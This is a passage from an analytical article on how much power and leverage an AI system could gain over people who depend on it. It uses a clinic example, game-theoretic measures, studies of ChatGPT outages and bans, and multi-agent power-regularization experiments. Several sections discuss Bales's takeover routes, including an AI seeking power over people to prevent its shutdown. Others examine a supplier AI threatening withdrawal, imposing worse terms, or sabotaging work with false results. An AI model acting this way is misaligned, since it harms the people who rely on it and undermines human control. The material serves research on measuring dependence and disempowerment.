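= E[sum of all rewards] = c

The inequality holds because a player's best action is at least as good as whatever the player actually does. The last line holds because the rewards always add up to c. The two sides are equal only if every player's strategy is as good as the best one, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

For example, suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point if the sides match, and the second wins a point if they differ, so c is 1. If both choose at random, neither can average more than 1/2 a point, so their POWER totals 1. If both always show heads, the first player has a POWER of 1 because heads wins, and the second also has a POWER of 1 because switching to tails would win. The total is then 2, since each player's POWER includes the chance to exploit the other's predictable play.

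Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the post that it seemed strange that the players' collective POWER is greater the worse they all play. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, replied that this makes sense because better play leaves the others fewer mistakes to exploit. Turner has since added a warning to a copy of Stavrianos's article, saying it is a misconception that the rewards used in AI training specify a system's goals. The theorem doesn't depend on that reading, because its rewards can be any scores a player gives to the outcomes.

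At equilibrium in a constant-sum game, then, one player can gain POWER only if others lose it. Midco and TurnTrout suspect that something similar holds more widely, and call the idea "power-scarcity", but in the comments midco calls the extension beyond constant-sum games a conjecture. *Summary of the sequence*, an overview of work that extends POWER to several agents, gives some experimental support. It reports that simulated agents with unrelated goals tended to compete unless the researchers actively worked to align their goals.

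A supplier and its client are not in a constant-sum game, because their total payoff depends on what they do. Suppose that A gains whatever the clinic loses by meeting a demand, and that A loses nothing by serving. When A serves, the two get a total of 10, however they divide it. When A doesn't serve, they get only the clinic's fallback, which is 9, 6 or 0 depending on the stage. The difference between these totals grows as the clinic becomes more dependent. Their interests are directly opposed over how to divide the 10, but both may gain when A serves.

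Multi-player POWER gives a strange result in this case. Suppose A and the clinic each want as much value as they can get, and the clinic accepts any demand that reduces its value by less than its withdrawal loss.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's POWER | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Clinic's POWER if A makes no demands | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clinic's POWER if A demands as much as the clinic will accept | 10 | 7 | 1 |

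As long as A makes no demands, its POWER rises from 0 to 9 and the clinic's stays at 10. The formula takes the other player's current strategy as given, and A's is generous. The clinic's POWER therefore falls only once A starts to use its leverage, which is too late to serve as a warning.

In the comments, TurnTrout mentions first considering defining power as the ability to enforce your will "even against the best efforts of the other players", but deciding that this wasn't quite right. That definition would have worked better here. The worst A can do to the clinic is refuse to serve, so the clinic's power would be 9, then 6, then 0, whatever A actually did. Oberman also defines human power by a worst case, because the measure is supposed to cover what the other party could do, even if it never does.

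### Does more power for AI mean less for people?

Some arguments that AI will disempower people assume that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. They conclude that because AI systems will gain power, people will probably lose it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, objects that the meaning of "power" changes partway through the argument. Power *over* others does have this "dual nature", at least when it is illegitimate, because nobody can dominate without someone being dominated. But one party can gain power *to* do things without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and so able to do more, while the patients also become able to do more.

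The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power is useful for almost any goal. Bales points out that this is a claim about "power to". It doesn't follow that people will have less power. Tarsney similarly describes power defined by what an agent can bring about as "not inherently rivalrous", but expects it to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

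Bales shows that an AI system can gain power to do things without anyone losing power. In the clinic example, A's power over someone grows, leaving that person much more vulnerable, although A has acquired no new tools, knowledge or actions. So a count of what an AI system can do by itself is a poor guide to human disempowerment.

People can welcome power over them, as a team may welcome a good coach's, so Bales keeps the word *domination* for illegitimate power over someone. A's position at stage 3 might count as domination if A could use it against the clinic's interests without answering to anyone, but a withdrawal loss of 10 is not enough to establish whether it does.

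Bales accepts that AI systems might still disempower people, and describes two main routes. A system might seek power over people to use their labour or to prevent them from shutting it down. Or it might gain power to do things in a way that harms people, such as by taking resources they need. On either route, Bales thinks the most radical outcomes are likely only under strong assumptions, such as some systems having goals that cover very long periods and very large scales.

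The route through power over people also seems to require what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone", where the system is capable enough to control people but not so capable that it has nothing to gain from their labour and nothing to fear from them. Leverage has a similar limit. However much the clinic depends on A, A gains nothing from that dependence unless the clinic can give it something A wants. This need not be labour, and could be data, money or an end to the audits.

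Bales also argues that the case for human disempowerment is most straightforward if force works better than trade. That is far from certain, since force invites retaliation and countries often find it cheaper to buy from each other than to fight. Trade can also bring power, and Bales mentions critics who make this complaint about the Bretton Woods institutions and China's Belt and Road Initiative. But Bales says that anyone who expects economic relationships with AI systems to disempower people still has to explain why and how that would happen. The clinic example supplies a small part of that explanation, because A can become able to impose worse terms through ordinary trade, without using force or doing anything to bring this about.

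A stronger party can behave better when it also depends on the weaker one. Bales cites Martin and colleagues (2008), who found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, while trade with many partners can raise it, because each country then relies less on peace with any one of the others. On this view, two countries keep the peace partly because both would lose by breaking it. The clinic has that protection only to the extent that A needs something from the clinic that it can't easily get elsewhere.

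## How much would people lose if the AI system stopped cooperating?

The clinic's withdrawal loss was easy to calculate because the example supplied the values. For any person or group, the general formula is

withdrawal loss = V(with) − V(without)

V(with) is the best value people can get while the system cooperates, and V(without) is the value of their fallback. The loss is never negative, because people who would do better without the system can ignore it.

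The formula uses what people could attain, but they may not know what that is. At stage 1, a manager who had never heard of B would expect the clinic to lose 4 without A, when it would actually lose only 1. The manager might therefore accept a demand that would leave the clinic 3 worse off. The demands A can get the clinic to accept depend partly on how much the clinic thinks it would lose without A.

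### Choosing a baseline

V(without) depends on how the researcher assumes A withdraws. Suppose at stage 3 the staff could relearn how to read scans in 90 days. If A stops without warning, the clinic loses 10 a day for the first 90 days and 4 a day after that. If A gives 90 days' notice and the staff retrain in the meantime, the clinic loses 4 a day from the day A stops.

| Length of withdrawal | Total loss, no warning | Loss per day, no warning | Loss per day, 90 days' notice |
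|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| One year | 2,000 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Five years | 7,840 | 4.3 | 4 |

The clinic loses more in total during a longer withdrawal, but its average daily loss can fall because it has time to adapt. The daily loss can also rise with the length of the withdrawal. If the clinic could read Monday's scans on Tuesday, it would lose very little from a one-day withdrawal, but it could not put off a month's scans. The baseline should therefore match the researcher's concern. The first day's loss matters most if a supplier might cut off hospitals in an emergency, and much less if the question is whether a country could manage without that supplier permanently.

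How much each person loses also depends on how many people lose the service at once. Suppose ten clinics at stage 1 use A, and B has room for only two more. If only one clinic lost A, it would go to B and lose 1 a day. If all ten lost A at once, two would go to B and eight would have to rely on their own staff, so the total loss would be 2 × 1 + 8 × 4 = 34 a day. Adding up what each clinic would lose if it alone lost A would give only 10 a day.

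A researcher could also compare the present with a world in which A had never existed. If the staff lost their skill only because A did the work, then without A they would still be reading 60 scans a day, worth 6. Against this baseline, the clinic gains 4 a day from A at stage 3, although it would lose 10 a day if A stopped now. The gain of 4 helps show whether adopting A was a good idea, but the loss of 10 limits what A can get from the clinic.

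### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to measure what one participant contributes to a group. We imagine the members arriving one at a time, in random order, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds to the total the group can produce. A member's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders.

The three players, the clinic, A and B, can be ordered in six ways. At stage 1, the clinic can produce 6 alone, 9 with B, and 10 with A, whether or not B is there too. A and B produce nothing without the clinic. At stages 2 and 3, B is still a player but adds nothing. A's credit in each order is as follows.

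| Order of arrival | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, A, B | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| Clinic, B, A | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| B, clinic, A | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 0 = 10 |
| A, clinic, B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, clinic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, clinic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | **1** | **2** | **5** |
| **Withdrawal loss** | **1** | **4** | **10** |

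At stages 2 and 3, A's Shapley value is half the withdrawal loss. A's work is worth nothing without a clinic that needs it, so the calculation splits the gain from cooperation equally between A and the clinic.

The two measures agree at stage 1 only by coincidence. A gets a credit of 4 when it arrives before B, although the clinic could replace A with B and lose only 1. If B were as good as A, the clinic would lose nothing by switching, but A's Shapley value would still be 4/6, or about 0.67. Assigning power to a supplier the clinic could replace without loss would be a mistake if B is sure to be available, but it could be a rough allowance for the chance that B is not.

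Political scientists have used the Shapley value to measure power in committees. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses this use and suggests that the order in which members join a coalition might matter because the last to join a winning one can presumably control how it shares out the winnings. De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, notes that Davide Grossi and Paolo Turrini have used the Shapley value to build a general measure of dependence in games. De Luca objects that in measures of this family a player can only be in or out of a coalition, which leaves out what players do individually, including acting against one another. A supplier's threats are an example of one player acting against another.

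### When a loss becomes leverage

A large withdrawal loss gives A leverage only if someone can use the prospect of withdrawal to get something from the clinic. Earlier writers had proposed measuring A's power by the changes A could cause in B's behaviour. In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a measure should also include two opportunity costs. The *strength* of A's power over B is what B would lose by refusing to do what A wants. The *cost* of A's power is what A can expect to lose by trying to influence B, including what A would lose by carrying out a threat if B refuses. A companion paper, *Measurement of social power in n-person reciprocal power situations* (1962), extends the analysis to larger groups whose members all have some power over one another.

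If A threatens to stop serving the clinic, the strength of its power is the clinic's withdrawal loss. Suppose that A's operator would also lose a profit of 3 a day by stopping. If the clinic's values already take the fee into account, Emerson's power advantage is the clinic's loss minus the operator's.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's loss if A withdraws | 1 | 4 | 10 |
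| Operator's loss if A withdraws | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Operator's power advantage | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| Price change if they split the gains equally | −1 | +0.5 | +3.5 |

The last row comes from bargaining theory. Rausser and Swinnen credit Harsanyi with bringing game theory into the study of social power, which only sociologists had studied until then. In the standard solution to the bargaining problem, due to John Nash, two parties who can pay each other freely divide their gains from cooperating equally. If the clinic's withdrawal loss is W, the two gain W + 3 by cooperating, so the operator's share is (W + 3)/2. It already gets 3, so the price would change by

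(W + 3)/2 − 3 = (W − 3)/2

This is half the power advantage, which gives some theoretical support for subtracting one party's dependence from the other's. The clinic could expect a discount at stage 1, while at stage 3 the operator could expect to charge 3.5 more, even though the clinic's business is worth no more to it than before.

The subtraction assumes that a loss of 3 to the operator is comparable with a loss of 10 to the clinic. But an operator with thousands of customers would hardly notice losing 3 a day, whereas the clinic might have to close if it lost 10.

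A threat also has to be credible. If the clinic rejects a demand, the operator can withdraw and lose 3 a day, or carry on and keep its profit. If this happens only once, the operator does better to carry on, and a clinic that knows this can safely reject the demand even at stage 3. The threat is more credible if another customer would pay as much for the same capacity, because withdrawing then costs the operator nothing. It is also more credible if the two deal with each other every day. A one-day refusal would cost the operator 3, but if it won a concession worth 2 a day, the operator would recover that loss within two days.

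A supplier can lose more by withholding its service when it has rivals. De Luca gives the example of four peasants who sell their labour to one landowner. If only two of them form a union and offer less work, wages rise, but the other two get the benefit and the union members end up worse off. If all four join, the wage reaches its maximum. A supplier that withholds its service while its rivals keep selling is in much the same position as the two union members.

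It also matters who can withdraw A's help. If A will serve anyone its operator tells it to serve, the operator has the leverage and A has none. Sometimes a third party makes the decision. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 over privacy concerns, so people who depended on the chatbot were also exposed to a regulator's decision.

Emerson held that any operational definition of power must refer to changes in B's conduct that result from A's demands. Withdrawal loss does not meet this condition by itself, because it can be estimated without anyone making a demand. Withdrawal loss is therefore better treated as a measure of dependence, and as an upper limit on leverage when the threat is to withdraw.

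Even observed behaviour can be hard to interpret. Emerson described *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. For example, a clinic that has to share patient data might decide that privacy matters less than it had thought. It would then resist less, but it would be just as dependent on A and just as exposed to A's next demand.

### What people lose when AI is unavailable

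Researchers have begun to estimate what people lose without AI, though mostly without testing how they would respond to a demand. The closest estimate of this loss comes from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026). In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, they asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average payment users would need rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the median rose from about $3 to about $11.

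The difference between the mean and the median matters for leverage. A supplier could get little from the half of users who would stop for $11, but 12% turned down even $500. The calculation didn't count any loss above $500, so the true mean may be higher.

These answers are hypothetical. Each person was asked about giving up AI individually, while friends and competitors presumably kept it. The question also covered every AI tool at once, so a user couldn't switch from ChatGPT to Claude. Losing just one tool should be a smaller loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that people might want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month.

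Total value to users can rise while individual users become less dependent. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the annual total for the United States reached $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion the year before, although the average user's valuation fell slightly between March and July. A company with more users may therefore have no more leverage over any one of them.

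In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked more than thirty AI services in their browsers. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks did not spend significantly more or less time working than those who stopped for one day. They became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. When asked how their social lives had changed, some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions that they would otherwise have asked an AI system.

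These users' fallback included other people, and it seems to have worked fairly well. But everyone in the study had agreed in advance to stop for $40 a week, which excluded the people with the most to lose. Working time is also a poor measure of output, since someone could work the same hours and get less done. About a fifth of those who were supposed to stop for two weeks and who completed the final survey did not fully comply.

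#### The Italian ban

Italy's ban lasted about four weeks. It gave researchers a natural experiment because it cut off users who had not chosen to stop. Two studies of programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, used the ban this way and reached different conclusions about beginners.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy and three other countries over the four working days before the ban and the first four after it. Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day, at least for the first two days, possibly because they had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before overall, but did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs.

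In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, and that beginners were affected most. Programmers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less. They argue that four days is too short to see the effects on software projects, which go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing.

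The two studies also count different things, which can change the answer. In an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the ban had no systematic effect on the total activity of programmers affiliated with an organisation, but they published fewer software releases for two working days before recovering. The longer study is probably the better guide to a lasting withdrawal, while the shorter one may be more relevant to a brief outage.

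Neither study shows what would happen if programmers lost AI altogether. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that Italians could still use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and could get around the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. The results are from 2023, when chatbots were much less capable and people had only had a few months to build their work around them.

Investors seem to have expected larger losses. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that shares in Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. This gap can't be read as a 9% loss of output, because share prices depend on expectations about the future and the gap may partly reflect fear of a longer ban or stricter regulation.

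#### Outages

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that fewer shares changed hands in the United States when ChatGPT was down. It covers eight outages during trading hours in 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that trading fell by roughly 10% of its average level, starting about half an hour into an outage. The delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The larger fall for companies with news that day supports this interpretation.

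*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found a smaller fall among private investors, whose trading volume dropped by 5.6%. But trading less does not necessarily leave investors worse off. An investor who waits two hours may lose nothing, and one who avoids a bad trade may gain. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of hedge funds, comes closer to measuring value. Funds that adopted generative AI earned 3–5% a year more than others, after adjusting for risk, and the researchers used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was responsible. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents evidence that prices also absorb information more slowly during outages.

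Researchers will have many more outages to study. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the analytics company Ookla counted the days on which users reported problems with an AI service at more than ten times that service's usual rate. Across four services, each counted separately, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. Part of the rise may come from growth in users, because Ookla compared each day with the median for the whole period.

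Some outages affect several suppliers at once. Miller (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, reported one on 3 September 2026. A user who planned to switch from one of these chatbots to another would have had a worse fallback that day than they expected.

### Do people lose the skill to manage without AI?

In the clinic example, withdrawal loss rose most when the staff forgot how to read scans. The best-known evidence that doctors could lose skills in a similar way comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI.

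In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or detection rates may have been falling anyway.

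If the clinic's staff lost the same proportion of their ability, about a fifth, their work at stage 2 would be worth 4.7 instead of 6, and the withdrawal loss would rise from 4 to 5.3. The clinic would be more dependent on the AI system, but its staff would still be far from the complete loss of skill at stage 3.

A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

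| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last.

The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the clinic would lose most just after a sudden withdrawal, and less as its staff got back into practice.

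The Norwegian trial cannot rule out a small lasting decline. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's adjusted figure of 0.69 is below that range, but its own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps it. The Norwegian trial also used a less well-tested measure of quality. Its less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period.

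AI may even improve unaided performance if people learn with it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained without it, although the study included only six doctors. On present evidence, researchers should measure the fallback in each case rather than assume that using AI makes it worse.

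### Telling help from disempowerment

Counting how much work AI does is one way to track whether it is gradually disempowering humans, but this would not separate good uses from bad ones. Programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of something important, or they may just be getting more done. Interviews could help tell these cases apart, as could checking whether people ever look at an AI system's decisions before approving them.

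Withdrawal loss has a similar problem if a researcher reports only the total. Suppose that at stage 1 A improves, so that its work is worth 13 to the clinic instead of 10. The withdrawal loss rises from 1 to 4. It also rises from 1 to 4 if A stays the same and B leaves the market. A's leverage increases equally in both cases, but in the first the clinic is better off than before and could still fall back on 9. Separating the two parts of the change shows the difference:

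change in withdrawal loss = change in V(with) − change in V(without)

A rise in V(with) means that the system has become more useful, and a fall in V(without) means that people have become less able to manage without it. Both can happen together. If A's work becomes worth 13 while the clinic loses B and its staff's skill, the clinic gains 3 on every day that A works and loses 9 on every day that it doesn't. If A is unavailable on a fraction p of days, the clinic comes out ahead when

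3(1 − p) > 9p, or p < 1/4

Few suppliers are that unreliable, so the clinic should welcome the change if withdrawal happens only by accident, as this calculation assumes. But if A's operator can credibly threaten to withdraw, it could demand nearly 13 a day instead of nearly 1, which could leave the clinic with almost nothing even if A never misses a day.

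## Which formal models already include others' dependence?

Computer scientists have had formal models of dependence since at least 1992, well before anyone proposed POWER as a measure. The early models record who needs whom, usually as a yes or no. More recent ones give numbers, such as how much one party could lose because of what another does. Several of these models show the clinic's growing dependence on A, and a definition from 2014 can be set up to give the clinic's withdrawal loss exactly.

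### Dependence theory

The early work comes from the study of *multi-agent systems*, in which several programs or robots with their own goals share an environment. Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, proposed a theory of dependence that such programs could compute with. In their definition, x depends on y for an action if the action would help achieve a goal of x's that y can achieve and x cannot. They argued that one can predict from x's dependence that x will want to influence y and that y will have the power to influence x. The claim about y's power is very close to Emerson's.

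*On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sichman and Demazeau, 2001) turned the theory into a procedure. Each agent keeps a record of the others' goals, abilities, resources and plans. To find out whom it depends on for a goal, an agent looks through its plans for that goal for actions it can't perform, and checks who can. It then checks whether that agent needs anything from it. The dependence is *mutual* if they need each other for the same goal, *reciprocal* if they need each other for different goals, and *unilateral* if only one needs the other.

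Sichman and Demazeau don't assume that agents are helpful by nature, so an agent uses these categories to decide whom to ask. Suppose a researcher can't write one section of an article, and two colleagues could. The researcher would do better to ask a colleague who needs something in return.

In the clinic example, the staff can't read 100 scans at any stage, so on this definition the clinic depends on A throughout. At stage 1 it also depends on B. When B leaves, the clinic no longer depends on B and its relation to A is unchanged, although Emerson would say that its dependence on A has risen. The change shows up only if we count how many agents the clinic could turn to.

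*Power, Dependence and Stability in Multiagent Plans* (Brainov and Sandholm, 1999) extended these networks to cases where an agent depends on a group, or a group on an agent. This is useful at stage 1, when the clinic could lose either A or B and still have every scan read, but could not lose both.

#### Dependence as needing a favour

*Dependence in games and dependence games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2011) gives a different definition of dependence, based on game theory. Player i depends on player j for an outcome if j's action in that outcome is a best response for i, meaning that no other action by j would be better for i, given what everyone else does.

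Grossi and Turrini's *Dependence Theory via Game Theory* illustrates mutual dependence with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so joint cooperation requires each to do the other a favour. Grossi and Turrini prove that outcomes with such circles of favours are the ones that would be stable if the players exchanged control of their moves. If each player chose the other's move, both would choose cooperation, because changing it to defection would reduce their own payoff from 2 to 0.

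This definition is good for explaining why people cooperate, but it doesn't track the loss of alternatives. Serving is the best thing A can do for the clinic at every stage, so the clinic always depends on A for that outcome. Ties also count as best responses, so the clinic would depend on A even if B were exactly as good and could step in at once, in which case A's choice would make no difference to the clinic.

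#### Dependence as a veto

Ben-Naim and Lorini (2014), in *Evaluating Power of Agents from Dependence Relations in Boolean Games*, give a definition that does take alternatives into account. In a *Boolean game*, each player controls some statements and can make each of them true or false. Each player's goal is a combination of such statements. If N is the set of all players, then

a depends on b if there is no joint strategy s of N without b such that, for every strategy t of b, s and t together achieve a's goal

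In other words, everyone else working together could not guarantee a's goal if b did its worst. This gives b a veto.

To apply the definition, let the players be the clinic, A and B, and let the clinic's goal be to have all 100 scans read. At stage 1, the goal is met if either A or B reads the scans. B can meet it whatever A does, so the clinic does not depend on A. At stage 2, the staff can read only 60 scans, so the goal is met only if A reads the scans. The other players have no strategy that guarantees the goal, so the clinic depends on A. It also depends on A at stage 3.

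The veto definition therefore captures the loss of B but not the loss of the staff's skill. If the clinic needed only 60 scans a day, the definition would capture only the loss of skill, because the staff could guarantee that goal at stages 1 and 2, and the clinic would come to depend on A only at stage 3.

A modeller can consider many goals instead of choosing one. Suppose the clinic's goal is to get a value of at least v, where v is a whole number from 1 to 10.

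| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the others can guarantee without A | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Goals for which the clinic depends on A | v = 10 | v = 7 to 10 | v = 1 to 10 |
| Number of such goals | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The last row equals the withdrawal loss because the clinic depends on A for exactly those values that it can get with A but not without A. A yes-or-no definition of dependence can therefore produce an amount if someone supplies the values.

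The definition also covers less obvious suppliers. Suppose A and B both run on the same company's computers at stage 1. The clinic then depends on neither A nor B, but it does depend on that company, because the staff can read only 60 of the 100 scans if the company shuts down.

Ben-Naim and Lorini compare their definition with an earlier one, under which a depends on b if b controls anything relevant to a's goal. Under that earlier definition, a person with a key to their own front door would depend on the neighbour who keeps the spare. Ben-Naim and Lorini think anyone who can achieve a goal alone should not count as dependent on others for it, and their definition meets this condition. It also does not assume that dependence passes along a chain. In their example, Mary depends on Bill, the only mechanic in town, and Bill depends on Alice, the only baker, but Mary may not want bread, so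 she need not depend on Alice.

The veto definition can overstate the clinic's fallback because it treats everyone except b as willing to help. For example, B might have no spare capacity at stage 1, or might charge so much that the clinic would rather do without. The definition accounts for these limits only if the modeller writes them into the game.

### The damage one hostile action could do

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure power in a way that suits AI systems trained to work in teams. They knew of the single-agent measures and thought it promising to extend them to several agents, but wanted something they could use in training straight away. They define the power of j over i as how much j could reduce i's return by acting against i for one step:

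power of j over i = E[i's return] − min over a of E[i's return if j takes action a now]

The return is all the reward i receives from now on. Everyone, including j, goes back to their usual strategy after the hostile step. If all of j's actions are equally bad for i, j has no power over i, because j's choice makes no difference to i.

#### Penalising power

Li and Dennis train each agent to maximise its task reward minus the power that others have over it, weighted by a factor λ. They show that this amounts to preparing the agent for partners who occasionally turn hostile.

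A one-step example shows why. An agent can choose a safe option worth 2, or a risky one worth 3 that its partner could reduce to 0. The partner's power is 0 over an agent that plays safe and 3 over one that takes the risk, so with the penalty the risky option is worth 3 − 3λ. Now suppose there is no penalty, but the partner turns hostile with probability λ. The risky option is then worth

3 × (1 − λ) + 0 × λ = 3 − 3λ

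The agent faces the same choice in both cases, and should play safe if λ is more than 1/3.

The argument is similar for longer tasks. Suppose a partner makes at most one hostile move, and the chance that it comes at any given step is λ. The agent's loss from a hostile move equals the partner's power at that step, so the expected loss equals the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the partner's power over all the steps.

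The penalty has to apply in every situation, including those that arise only after a hostile move. Suppose a team avoids forming an assembly line because any one member could stop it. If the agents considered power only at the start of the task, they would have no reason to guard against a second failure after the first, and might form an assembly line with the partner that had just failed them.

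#### The kitchen experiment

Li and Dennis tested the idea in a simulation based on the video game *Overcooked*, in which two agents make soup. One can fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The agents share a pot in the middle, and each has a private pot further away. Neither agent can take an ingredient out of a pot, so one wrong ingredient spoils the soup.

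The agents can make the most soups, nine in 105 steps, if one uses the shared pot and the other uses its private pot. But the agent using its private pot walks past the shared one and could easily spoil the other's soup. If both use their private pots, they make eight soups and neither can interfere.

Li and Dennis tried two training methods, one for each side of the equivalence. PRIM (Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation) subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward. SBPR (Sample Based Power Regularization) makes the partner act against the agent at randomly chosen steps, without an explicit penalty. With λ at 0.25, the averages over five runs were as follows:

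| | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |

PRIM reduced the task reward by 10% and power by about 60%. The fall in reward is about what we would expect if the agents stopped using the shared pot and made eight soups instead of nine. Power can be larger than the reward because Li and Dennis sum power over all 105 steps. On average, a single hostile action would have lowered agent 0's reward by about 2.1 without the penalty and 0.8 with PRIM.

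In a second version, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing the wrong ones causes an explosion that costs 100,000. Li and Dennis set λ at 0.0001. Agents trained without a penalty earned 104.7, but the power over them was about 140,000 and 242,000. With PRIM, they earned 94.2 and the power over them fell to 138 and 132. SBPR did not reliably remove the danger. Its agents faced hostile moves at only one step in 10,000, so they had little chance to learn from those moves, and the power over the agents was about 297,000 and 78,000.

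So two methods that are nearly equivalent in theory can give very different results when the danger is rare but severe. PRIM also has a practical drawback, because it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and try a different action, which nobody can do with a real clinic.

#### Refusal and sabotage

If the worst A can do to the clinic is refuse to serve it for a day, and the clinic can switch to its fallback that same day, then A's power in Li and Dennis's sense is 1, 4 and 10 at the three stages, the same as the withdrawal loss for one day. But the formula keeps the clinic's strategy fixed, so it counts a fallback only if the clinic is ready to use it. If the clinic's only plan is to send its scans to A and wait, it loses 10 from a refusal at every stage, even when B has room for more customers. Keeping the strategy fixed is reasonable for a sudden failure, but it overstates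 what A could gain from a long dispute, since the clinic would have time to find B.

The penalty can give the clinic a reason to maintain its fallback. Suppose that at stage 2 the clinic could prevent the move to stage 3 by paying c a day to keep its staff in practice. With the penalty, it would get 10 − c − 4λ if it paid and 10 − 10λ if it didn't. Paying is better when

c < 6λ

With λ at 0.1, the clinic should be willing to give up as much as 0.6 a day for practice that doesn't change its results as long as A keeps serving.

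Li and Dennis's measure also counts sabotage. Suppose A could send back false results, which would do 30 worth of harm before anyone noticed and also deprive the clinic of the 10 it normally gets. A's power would then be 40 at all three stages, even though at stage 1 the clinic could replace A and lose only 1. In the kitchen, too, the power comes from sabotage, because the agent at the shared pot needs nothing from its partner except to be left alone.

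The larger number is still valid. A could win concessions from the clinic by threatening either to falsify results or to withdraw, and Li and Dennis want teams that can survive failures and attacks of every kind. But a large score doesn't show that the clinic lacks alternatives, and it may lead the clinic to choose the wrong remedy. A second supplier protects the clinic if A refuses to help, but protection against false results requires checking A's work or limiting A's access. A modeller who wanted to measure only dependence could restrict j's hostile actions to withholding help.

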